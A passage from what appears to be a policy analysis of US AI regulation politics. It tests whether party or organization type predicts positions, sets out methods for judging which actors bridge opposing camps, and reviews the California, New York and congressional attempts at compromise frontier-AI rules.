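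The 45 submissions that Carvão and colleagues read closely are more informative. Type of organization was a good guide to positions on preemption but a poor guide to positions on testing. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several venture capital firms asked for federal rules to override state ones, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. On testing, Anthropic wanted compulsory tests if there was evidence of critical national security risks, IBM preferred voluntary assessments to mandatory audits, and a16z objected to compliance rules based on "speculative fear". The paper describes IBM favorably as an advocate of responsible AI, but Carvão is a former IBM executive and a venture capital investor.

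An actor's type of organization is thus a reasonable first guide to its position on preemption and to how strict it wants the rules to be. Companies' own earlier statements are more useful for predicting which of them will accept compulsory testing. We still don't know whether beliefs generally predict positions better than organization type does, because none of these studies recorded beliefs first and then checked them against later positions.

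### Is the division now simply partisan?

Party affiliation is a serious alternative to any list of camps because anyone can look it up. If legislators divided purely along party lines, knowing a legislator's camp would add nothing to knowing their party.

The NOTUS database of attitudes in Congress allows a rough test of how well party predicts attitudes to AI. Guessing that every Republican is positive about AI and every Democrat critical would be right for about 65% of the members in the database, compared with about 40% if everyone were given the most common label. Party is therefore very informative, but guessing by party is wrong for about a third of members.

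*As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) argues that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws clarified where each party's factions stood. The order did not unite Republicans, and Bannon called it "entirely unenforceable". Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a wider rift between technology libertarians, including Musk and Senator Ted Cruz, and the nationalist populists who traditionally form Trump's base. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks's influence for the policy's unpopularity.

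The populists' numbers do not necessarily give them power inside the party. Humans First, a group that claims to represent the MAGA base, has no influence in the White House, according to people Axios describes as familiar with the administration. Republican legislators may follow the president on a vote even if they agree with Bannon. Party affiliation could then predict how members vote better than it predicts how they would vote if their leaders left them free to choose.

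Cooperation across party lines has also lasted. In 2024 Mehlman and Perault cited an AI accountability bill by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune, who had been unable to agree on antitrust. In September 2026 the same two senators were discussing a duty of care for frontier developers. One pair of senators is weak evidence about Congress as a whole, but these two kept talking while attitudes to AI became more partisan.

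Voters could still push the parties apart. Saunders argues that people with consistent views on technology will move toward the party whose leaders share them. At the time, voters in polls ranked AI well below inflation, health care and immigration as a priority, which suggested any such movement would be slow. Gage cites a November NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results are not directly comparable, since a voter can call many issues major without ranking any of them first.

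The evidence from social media is weaker. *AI discourse analyzed* compares claims about AI on Bluesky, where users lean left, and Truth Social, where they lean right. According to the text, 64% of the Bluesky claims were very negative, compared with 15% on Truth Social, but a reader pointed out that the chart seemed to show something different. One of the researchers replied that the work was exploratory and not rigorous enough for firm conclusions. They judged polarization over AI to be milder than polarization over more mainstream issues.

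Party seems to predict positions better on some questions than on others. State legislators divided by party on formal regulation, but senators voting in committee on children's chatbots did not, and Republicans disagree among themselves about preemption. The new Congress offers a better test because Democrats will control which bills reach a vote. If Hawley and other Republican critics of AI companies stop supporting testing and liability bills once Democratic leaders take them up, party will have become the better predictor.

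## Testing whether an actor bridges two camps

Calling an actor a bridge between two camps can mean that it holds views between theirs, has contacts in both, has proposed terms both accept, or has already changed a vote or a bill. An actor can do any of these without the others. For example, a senator may have friends in every camp but hold extreme views, and a moderate think tank may influence nobody. Each claim therefore needs its own test, and it helps to decide beforehand what evidence would disprove the claim.

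| Claim | Test | Disqualifying observation |
|---|---|---|
| Position | On the questions that divide the camps, the actor prefers options between theirs | The middle score comes from strong views on opposite sides, from inconsistent answers or from missing ones |
| Ties | The actor deals directly with members of both camps who don't deal with each other | All its known ties lead to one camp, or its contacts already work together without it |
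| Acceptance | Named members of both camps endorse the same text, which the actor proposed | One camp endorses only a general principle, or each endorses a different version |
| Change | After the actor's proposal, a bill's text or a vote changes in a way that wins over members of the other camp | The change was already under way, or the new supporters would have voted yes anyway |

Anyone who claims that an actor bridges two camps also has to name the camps. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, may link right populists with the frontier-safety camp but have no influence on the light-touch camp.

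### A position between the camps

Anyone who agrees with each camp about half the time lands near the middle of a one-dimensional map. Good Authority's *The real extremists are American voters, not politicians* gives the example of an uncle who wants the government to take over health care and also wants to jail gay people. These views, one very liberal and one very conservative, cancel out in an average, but nobody would choose the uncle to negotiate a compromise.

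In *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) argues that ideology scores measure how consistently people take one side, which researchers mistake for how extreme their views are. Broockman surveyed Americans on twelve issues, offering seven policies on each. Option 3 was the typical Democratic policy, 5 was the typical Republican one, and 4 was in between. Options 1 and 2 were further left than nearly all Democrats in Congress, and 6 and 7 were further right than most Republicans. Someone who picks 1 on one issue and 7 on another averages 4, the same as someone who picks 4 on both. On a typical issue, about 30% of respondents chose one of the two most left-wing options, but hardly anyone had an average that far left. People with middling scores were no more likely than others to support the moderate policies.

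The scores can also make a moderate look extreme. Broockman imagines a district where a majority of voters takes the liberal side on each of five issues, though every voter is conservative on some of them. A representative who follows the majority every time gets a more liberal score than any voter in the district. To look representative, they would have to vote against the majority on a couple of issues, no matter which. Similarly, an actor who wanted only mild duties on frontier developers, but wanted them on every question, would look like a hard-liner, and an analyst searching the middle of the map for bridges would miss them.

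In *Moderates*, Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) try to separate genuine centrists from people who only look like them by examining the pattern of each person's answers. Suppose people are asked whether they support three rules for frontier AI, from mildest to strictest: published safety plans, outside audits and a government veto over releases. People whose views differ only in strictness will support none, only the first, the first two or all three. Someone who opposes safety plans but wants a veto doesn't fit this pattern, even if their total score is moderate.

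With more questions, the method can compare three explanations of each person's answers.

- *A place on the line.* The chance of a yes depends on the question and on the person's place on the line, as in the standard model of roll-call votes.
- *Genuine but idiosyncratic views.* The chance of a yes to question j is λ_j, which differs from question to question but is the same for everyone in this group.
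- *Inattention.* The chance of a yes is always one half.

Fowler and colleagues applied this to 285,485 respondents in surveys from 2010 to 2018. The line best described about 73% of them, while 21% had idiosyncratic views and 6.5% were inattentive. Usually, more than half of the people with scores near the middle fitted the line. The method also passed a simple check, identifying centrists as the people most likely to oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15.

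In a reply also titled *Moderates*, Broockman and Lauderdale (2025) object that the comparison favors the line. Everyone in the idiosyncratic group must have the same λ_j on each question, so the group can hold only one kind of unusual voter. The line has room for many kinds, so people who fit none of the three descriptions well usually end up on it. Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 2,500 voters whose views varied on two subjects. The method classed many of those who were liberal on the first and conservative on the second as idiosyncratic, but it classed voters with the reverse combination as ideological centrists. Applied to AI actors, it might class a supporter of both safety duties and federal override as idiosyncratic, but an opponent of both as a moderate.

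The objection is strong because it follows from the structure of the model. Fowler and colleagues' own results also support it, since the idiosyncratic group shrank when they allowed a second dimension. The share of centrists among Americans with middling scores remains uncertain.

The dispute makes little practical difference to a map of AI actors, because the method needs at least 20 questions per respondent and there are only seven main questions about frontier rules. A coder therefore has to read the answers one at a time instead. An actor who prefers voluntary audits to both compulsory audits and no audits passes the position test on that question. An actor with one strong view from each camp fails the test but may still be useful, because it can offer a trade, such as strict duties in exchange for a single national law. The acceptance test covers whether anyone would take the trade.

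### Ties to both camps

Network analysts often look for bridges with a measure called betweenness. To score a candidate, they find the shortest chain of ties between each pair of other actors and check whether the candidate is on it. If several chains are equally short, the candidate gets credit for the fraction that include it. The score is the total credit divided by the number of pairs.

In a hypothetical network of seven actors, six form two trios, each with all three members tied to one another. The seventh actor, X, is tied to one member of each trio. The other six actors form 15 pairs. Nine of these pairs have one member in each trio and connect only through X, so X scores 9/15, or 0.60.

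The first trio's contact, the member tied to X, connects its two partners to X and to all three members of the other trio, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs out of 15, or 0.53. The second trio's contact also scores 0.53, and the remaining four actors score zero. The contacts score nearly as high as X although neither has a direct tie to the other trio, so betweenness alone doesn't identify the bridge. Removing actors to see whether the network splits doesn't identify it either, because removing X separates the two trios, but removing a contact also separates its two partners from everyone else.

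The sociologists Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez proposed a measure that accounts for group membership. They look for chains in which one actor reaches another only through a broker, then classify the broker by which group each of the three belongs to.

| Broker's role | First actor's group | Broker's group | Last actor's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | A | A | A |
| Consultant | A | B | A |
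| Representative | A | A | B |
| Gatekeeper | A | B | B |
| Liaison | A | B | C |

If X belongs to neither trio, it is a liaison twice, once in each direction between its two contacts. Each contact is a representative twice, when it carries something from each of its two partners to X, and a gatekeeper twice, when it carries something from X to each partner. Counting each role separately distinguishes X from its contacts, but a simple total would rank each contact above X, by four to two. The roles also depend on how the analyst draws the camps. If the analyst assigns X to the first trio, X becomes a representative and a gatekeeper instead of a liaison.

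Both measures are unreliable when ties are private. Suppose X's two contacts also talk to each other, but nobody has recorded it. Adding that tie lowers X's betweenness from 0.60 to zero, because the shortest paths between the trios no longer pass through X, while each contact's score stays at 0.53. X also stops being a liaison. In Washington, where much negotiation is private, an actor can look indispensable only because its meetings are the only ones on record.

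For frontier AI, the most reliable evidence of a tie is a joint bill, a joint letter, shared funding or an exchange of drafts. Appearing on the same panel is weaker evidence, because the speakers may never have met before. Even a well-documented tie shows only that an actor could carry terms between the camps. An actor whose influence comes from being the only contact between the two sides may prefer to keep them apart.

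### Terms that both camps accept

A bill with many supporters may have them all in one camp. Community Notes, a feature of the social network formerly called Twitter, deals with the same problem. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. The published algorithm looks for notes that people with different viewpoints rate highly. It predicts each rating as

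rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant. People rate a note highly when its slant matches their viewpoint, and the last term accounts for that approval. The note's intercept, i_n, measures the remaining approval. The program estimates viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, without data on anyone's party. It also penalizes large intercepts more than large slants, so approval is attributed to viewpoint where possible. A note generally needs an intercept of about 0.40 before the network shows it to everyone.

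Scoring a bill would work the same way, with supporters counting as 1 and opponents as 0. Suppose ten actors belong to a camp with a viewpoint of −1 and five to a camp with a viewpoint of +1. To keep the arithmetic simple, μ is 0.5, all actors are equally generous and there are no penalties.

| | Support in the first camp | Support in the second camp | Total support | Slant | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
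| Bill P | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 10 of 15 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bill Q | 6 of 10 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 15 | +0.1 | 0.2 |

The bills have the same number of supporters, but only Q has support that viewpoint doesn't explain. In this simple case, the intercept is the average of the two camps' support rates minus 0.5, so the camps count equally whatever their size. An intercept of 0.40 would require the two rates to average 90%, which is a high standard for a bill.

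The formula would be hard to use on real frontier bills. It needs many actors who have rated many of the same texts, and most companies have taken positions on only a few. A company may also oppose a bill it could accept in order to get a better one, and Community Notes raters have less reason to bargain in this way. A bill that required almost nothing might get a very high intercept, so the coder should report the intercept beside a list of the bill's duties.

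Two camps can accept the same text for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorized agreement", for a deal on what to do that leaves the reasons unsettled. It recommends such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. The proposal concerns scholars who focus on AI's present harms and those who focus on its long-term dangers. For example, both might support rules on publishing research that others could misuse, one group because criminals might exploit it and the other because it could speed up the open development of dangerous systems.

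Stix and Maas use historical examples to support the case for cooperation. Public infighting among nanotechnology experts in the early 2000s may have weakened their influence on policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for genetic engineering, and a united group of experts helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Three chosen cases can't establish that unity caused the successes, since experts may find it easier to unite when a policy is already within reach.

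They warn that nobody has worked out where the agreement ends, so it may collapse when AI changes or a new question comes up. An early deal on one policy may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better one. They think the worst outcome is agreement on a vague principle such as responsible development, which hides the dispute without producing a rule. They suggest limiting the agreement to something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

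Keith reports that all three panelists at a Washington event on December 1, 2026 agreed AI needs more oversight. Matt Schruers of CCIA wanted one consistent national standard, while Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and override state laws only where they directly conflict with federal law. Both could endorse the phrase "national standard", but they would probably disagree about how strong to make it. On audits, Schruers wanted lawmakers first to define what an audit would measure, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, raised the problem of companies that choose and pay their own auditors. The panelists had no proposed text to accept or reject, so their agreement doesn't pass the acceptance test.

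There is some evidence that transparency rules have gained acceptance across camps. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2025) complained that hostility between "accelerationists" and "safetyists" was making compromise impossible, and called California's SB 53 good in many ways. Praise from a think tank on the right suggests that the law's appeal extended beyond the frontier-safety camp. But a commentator who praises a law after the governor has signed it gives up less than a company that endorses it while its passage is still contested.

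### A change in votes or text

The change test requires a sequence of dated documents: the earlier draft, the actor's proposal, the new draft, and a statement or vote from someone in the other camp who has changed position. Without that statement or vote, the actor may only have lobbied well. When California legislators softened a 2024 bill on social media and children along the lines Meta had recommended, that was evidence of Meta's influence, but not evidence that Meta had bridged two camps.

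Public officials often acknowledge a proposal without adopting it. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) discusses Love's explanation that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court. Similarly, a mention in a committee report or a governor's speech does not show that a proposal was adopted.

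A lopsided vote is poor evidence that a bill's sponsor bridged two camps, because most of the members might have voted for any popular bill on the subject. A member's switch from opposing one draft to supporting the next is much stronger evidence, particularly if the member cites the amendment as the reason.

### Six candidates

Judged by policy position, Dean Ball, a policy writer affiliated with several think tanks, has the best claim to bridging the camps. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorize competing private bodies to certify frontier developers. Companies that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return nobody could sue them under tort law, the law of civil injuries, for what customers did with their models. The proposal falls between no outside checks and compulsory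 audits, and between full liability and a blanket shield. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply, which might matter to the present-harms camp.

Ball's acknowledgments are also evidence of ties. Ball thanks Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the free-market analyst Adam Thierer. Ball also thanks Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster of AI catastrophe. But Ball writes that some of them helped in a single conversation, and thanking someone doesn't show that they accept the proposal. To pass the acceptance test, Ball would need someone like Casado and someone like Calvin to endorse the same text.

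Anthropic belongs to the frontier-safety camp by position, so it could only represent that camp to other developers. It is often the first company people suggest as a bridge because it builds frontier models and wants binding rules for them. The best evidence for it as a bridge is its record on California's SB 1047. The bill's author amended it after Anthropic asked for changes, and Anthropic then moved toward support. Crediting Anthropic with particular amendments would require comparing its requests with the new text. Even if it deserves that credit, the amendments did not persuade the other large developers to support the bill.

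Hawley fails the position test because few proposals in Congress are stricter than the testing bill he wrote with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. He passes the ties test for right populists and the Democrats who want binding safety rules, because he has sponsored bills with both Blumenthal and Dick Durbin. A committee voted 22–0 for Hawley and Blumenthal's bill on children's chatbots, but that doesn't count as a change on frontier rules. The two senators agree on the testing bill, but their camps have not yet reached an agreement on it.

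Fiefia takes a middle position on one question, since he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to Congress and other AI issues to the states. Keith reports that Fiefia also criticized a proposed federal clause that would hold off state rules for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". But his own bill would have had Utah require safety protocols and incident reports from AI companies, which partly covers the risks he would leave to Congress. These positions are consistent if he sees state law as a substitute until Congress acts, and he did argue that states had stepped in because Congress hadn't. He withdrew the bill in 2026 after the White House opposed it, so he has not yet changed any votes or won acceptance from the light-touch camp.

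The remaining two candidates have profiles that suggest bridging, but that is not enough to classify them as bridges. Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser leads the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI, so the group plausibly connects the frontier-safety camp with conservatives. But a group that takes one camp's message to a new audience represents that camp, and it becomes a bridge only if it also brings back terms the camp accepts. Sam Liccardo is a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley. Any representative from there is likely to know both technology executives and Democrats who want to regulate them, so his district alone is not evidence of mediation. Both entries should stay open until a coder has found dated positions, joint bills or letters, and endorsements from a second camp.

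The table sums up the results for frontier rules. "Partly" means some of the required evidence exists, and "open" means there is too little evidence to decide.

| Candidate | Position | Ties | Acceptance | Change | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not met | Open | Not met | Partly | Its July 2024 letter on SB 1047, which came before the amendments | OpenAI's August 2024 letter opposing the bill |
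| Dean Ball | Met | Partly | Open | Open | The terms and acknowledgments in Ball | None of the people thanked has a recorded endorsement |
| Josh Hawley | Not met | Met | Partly | Not met | Nextgov on the testing bill with Blumenthal | Newsmax on the 22–0 vote, which concerned chatbots |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Sam Liccardo | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
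| Doug Fiefia | Partly | Open | Not met | Not met | Keith on the division between state and federal roles | Broadband Breakfast on the White House's opposition to his bill |

None of the six actors passes all four tests, partly because the tests are demanding. However, 12 of the 24 entries are open, which is too many to rank the actors.

### "Honest brokers" in public comments

Public comments to federal agencies seem a good place to look for actors who bridge camps, because companies, campaigners and academics all answer the same questions. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests about AI and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. They borrow the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an "issue advocate", who uses evidence to narrow the choices toward a preferred policy, and an "honest broker", who uses it to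 widen them.

Adjusted for length, comments from universities, governments, trade groups and civil society organizations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses. Civil society groups cited every kind of source at least twice as often as businesses, and Tran and colleagues conclude that these groups are acting as honest brokers.

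That conclusion goes beyond the data, which do not record what policy a comment supports or how it uses a citation. A campaign group could look like a broker because it cites court cases, government reports and scientific papers, even if it uses them all to support a single demand. The same measure could mistake a business for an advocate if it proposes a workable compromise without citing anything. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that citation patterns are only an indirect sign of a commenter's role.

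Self-citation is another reason to look at organizations one by one. Just 38 commenters made 55% of all self-citations, and they included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade groups. An organization of any type that mainly cites itself adds little to the range of evidence.

Comments could provide better evidence of bridging if coders also recorded which policy each one favored and whether it cited the other camp's work. Such citations may be rare. Tran and colleagues mention a study in which Alexander Furnas and colleagues found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by congressional committees and think tanks were cited by both partisan sides. A commenter who regularly used evidence from both camps would be worth investigating, but the coder would still have to find out whether either camp accepted the commenter's proposals.

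### Simulated coalitions

Researchers have also looked for likely partners by simulation. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui et al., 2026) uses language-model agents to stand in for governments, companies and other actors, based on public records of their past actions. Given a policy, an agent can name a partner and propose a joint action, stating what it offers, what it asks for and why working together is better. The proposal counts as reciprocated if the partner's agent, without having seen it, also makes a proposal to the first agent.

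The agents made 74 proposals across 15 laws and other policies. Fourteen were reciprocated, forming seven pairs, which Le and colleagues call coalitions. One paired Anthropic with OpenAI on SB 1047, and another paired Anthropic with the governor of California on SB 53.

In August 2024 Anthropic leaned toward supporting the amended SB 1047 while OpenAI opposed it, so the companies did not behave like a coalition on the bill. The simulated pairing may still reflect a real common interest, since both companies would have had to comply with the bill and both had objections to it. But agents reciprocate whenever each approaches the other, even if their aims differ. Le and colleagues describe this pair as a coalition within a bloc, which suggests that the agents treated two AI developers as natural allies on a question where the real developers disagreed.

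The SB 53 pair fits the record better, since Anthropic endorsed the bill and Governor Newsom signed it. But two actors can support a law without negotiating with each other. Le and colleagues note the same limit in their close examination of a federal program to give researchers computing power. The simulation paired Nvidia with Microsoft, and both companies contributed, but they made separate commitments to the government rather than a deal with each other.

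The instructions also affect how many bridges appear. In a simulation of American limits on chip exports to China, the agents formed 77 coalitions, none with members from both sides. When the researchers required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both sides. A user who asks the agents to find a bridge may therefore get one whether or not the real actors would cooperate. Separate agents were also worse at predicting whom a policy would help or harm than a single model that considered all the actors together.

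Simulated pairs are best used to suggest what to look for in the record, such as a joint letter or matching amendments. When members of the new Congress reintroduce a frontier bill in 2027, researchers could publish the simulated pairs before the first company letters arrive, then count how many of the paired companies actually worked together.

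## What happened when actors tried to write rules both sides could accept

Between 2024 and 2026, American politicians made four serious attempts at AI rules that opposing camps could both accept. The attempts in California and New York led to laws. A Senate deal on freezing state AI laws collapsed within two days. Two House members offered federal safety duties in exchange for overriding state laws, and the terms were still changing in December 2026.

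### California after the veto

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 1047, first tried to win over developers by softening the bill. In August 2024 he dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. These changes won cautious support from Anthropic but not from Google, Meta or OpenAI. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

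Newsom announced the same day that outside experts would help the state design better rules. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, co-led their working group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. It recommended more disclosure by developers about their safety practices, outside risk assessments, legal protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting to the state, but did not endorse a bill.

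Wiener already had a smaller bill before the legislature, SB 53, which dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added requirements that developers publish safety plans and report incidents, in line with the experts' recommendations. He left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and a requirement for outside audits was removed before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill, though OpenAI did not, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

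The working group appears to have been the broker, because it gave Newsom terms that neither Wiener nor the companies had written. But SB 53 was far milder than SB 1047, and Newsom might have signed a bill that mild without any report. The group still deserves some credit, because SB 53 became stricter after the report came out, so the experts did more than give Wiener an excuse to weaken his proposal.

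### New York's amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would pass agreed amendments in the next session, an option open to any New York governor. She was therefore both the broker and the person whose consent the sponsors needed.

The sponsors, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, accepted much smaller fines and gave up the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. They kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and gained a state office funded by developers. The office may matter more than it seems, because the act gives New York's financial regulator some power to write rules, which Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) it could use to demand better disclosures. But Bullock doubts that a state financial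 agency could regulate Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal government could.

Anthropic and OpenAI both came to support at least the core of the act. By then, agreeing added little burden, because California already required large developers to do most of the same things.

The super PAC network Leading the Future kept campaigning against Bores after the bill had lost its strictest terms, which suggests that it objected to more than those terms. Hochul endorsed Bores's opponent in the congressional primary, even though she and Bores had agreed on a text for the bill.

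### The Blackburn–Cruz deal

Senator Ted Cruz's proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws was at risk of failing by late June 2025. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected partly because her state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29, she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the freeze to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness.

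The exemption protected a state law only if the law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and companies could have argued that almost any strict law did. Child-safety advocates and populist conservatives rejected the deal. Blackburn withdrew from it the next day, saying that the wording failed to protect the people who most needed it and that Congress should pass its own safeguards before stopping the states. The amendment to strike the whole freeze then passed 99–1 with her support.

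Supporters of frontier rules had little reason to save the compromise, because it contained no federal duties on developers. They wanted something in place of a freeze, and Cruz had offered them a shorter one with more exceptions. Blackburn could not get the groups whose concerns she had taken up to back the compromise, a common problem for brokers who negotiate on behalf of people who are not in the talks.

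### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican trained as a computer engineer, had supported the 2025 freeze. He then spent months looking for a Democrat to co-sponsor an override of state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had long favored more oversight of AI, agreed after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model. By Bullock's account, both made important concessions, with Obernolte accepting binding federal duties and Trahan accepting a broad override. According to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), they released a draft with two more members from each party on June 4, 2026, and asked for comments before introducing a bill.

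The federal duties went further than those in California or New York. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire "independent verification organizations", private bodies federally licensed to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. State attorneys general could help enforce the law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that the law would raise the authorized budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would run the system, to $100 million a year. CAISI's appropriation at the time was $15 million.

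In return, states would be barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Development meant a developer's work before deployment, such as training a model or deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws on subjects such as civil rights and product liability would still apply. CAISI's authority would also end after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, so Congress would have had to renew both provisions to keep them.

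Readers disagreed about which state laws the draft would preempt. Trahan's office listed a California law on summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content, but described the three frontier laws as "federalized". Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) said the draft would leave Illinois's SB 315 in force.

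### Opposite objections to one draft

Two business trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Most public reaction was hostile, though the critics wanted different things. The table uses the critics' own statements, including one from the labor federation AFL-CIO in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

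| Actor | The override | The federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Against any limit on states' power over AI | Would applaud "any serious effort" |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Against; a "generational mistake" | Open |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Against in this draft | For licensed verifiers; finds the whole too weak |
| Public Citizen | Against | Too weak without federal staff to enforce them |
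| Rep. Chip Roy, Texas Republican | Against; a "non-starter" | Open |
| Bullock | For, if it covers only what the federal rules cover | For, with stronger enforcement and whistleblower protection |
| NetChoice, a technology trade group | No stated objection | Against the "aggressive auditing regime" |

If NetChoice and Public Citizen had both opposed the draft, a vote would have put them on the same side, even though NetChoice found the duties too heavy and Public Citizen found them too light. This is the package-bill problem from the mapping exercise, in which actors with opposite views vote the same way. The sponsors could not have satisfied both groups by adjusting the duties, because any move toward one group's position would have been a move away from the other's.

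Direct complaints that the override was too narrow are harder to find, but the industry's arguments imply one. Keith reported that Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA has warned about conflicting state rules on age verification and differing definitions of AI products. The draft would have left many such rules alone because they concern how companies offer AI to the public. CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and only a few AI laws nationwide deal with frontier safety. An override limited to those few would produce an unknown and perhaps small share of the savings.

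The largest organized opposition came in a letter to congressional leaders on June 18, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signers included service employees' and teachers' unions, the AI Now Institute, the antitrust group Open Markets Institute, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and a co-sponsor of California's SB 53. The Alliance for Secure AI also signed, which gives it a documented tie to the present-harms and left-populist camps. (The list of signers includes "Minnesota House of Representatives", probably the workplace of someone who filled in the form. A coder should not record the chamber as a signatory.)

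The signers argued that nobody can separate the development of a model from its use. A state that forbids chatbots from helping people build bioweapons is telling companies to train them differently, so a company could claim that the state is regulating development. Critics of a California bill on children's chatbots had already objected that it would force developers to change how they train models. The signers also feared that the threat of years of litigation would stop state attorneys general from bringing even cases they would win.

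Bullock gives this fear some support. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure how courts would read it. Bullock considers the wording relatively narrow but thinks a court would probably apply it to more than the three frontier laws. The signers may have exaggerated how many laws the draft would reach, but the sponsors had no precedent to reassure them.

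Trahan's harder problem was probably opposition within her own party. On the day of the release, the three co-chairs of the Democrats' House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy (2026) said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". One of them, Ted Lieu, had led the earlier bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte. In Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against the override, and Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) describes a letter from local groups including Common Cause and chapters of Indivisible. The June letter from more than 200 state legislators was harder to dismiss as partisan because its signers were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent.

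Trahan kept negotiating. By June 9 she was telling reporters that something needed to happen that year, and Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported her saying that the text could change.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors divided most of the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena reports in one place that all 11 cleared the House Science Committee and in another that only the bills assigned to that committee did, so the number that cleared is uncertain. The rules for frontier developers went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the six sponsors introduced on July 23. The table compares it with the June draft, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

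| Term | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State rules it would override | Laws specifically regulating the development of any AI model | Frontier rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| End of the override | After three years | No end date |
| "Large" developer | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
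| Licensed verifier | Every large developer | Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending |
| Power to halt a model | None | Temporary emergency orders |
| Whistleblowers | Limited protection | No protection |

Obernolte's side gave up most of the override's breadth but gained its permanence. In December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still attacking the three-year limit from the June draft, but the July override might have lasted much longer. Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets of the July clause barring states from imposing "new" obligations, although that wording might seem to spare existing laws.

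The emergency orders would give something to each side. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. Developers could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. People worried about catastrophe would get a power that none of the three state laws contains. Developers would get some protection from directives like the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, though officials might still act on other grounds, such as foreign access.

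### Who changed sides

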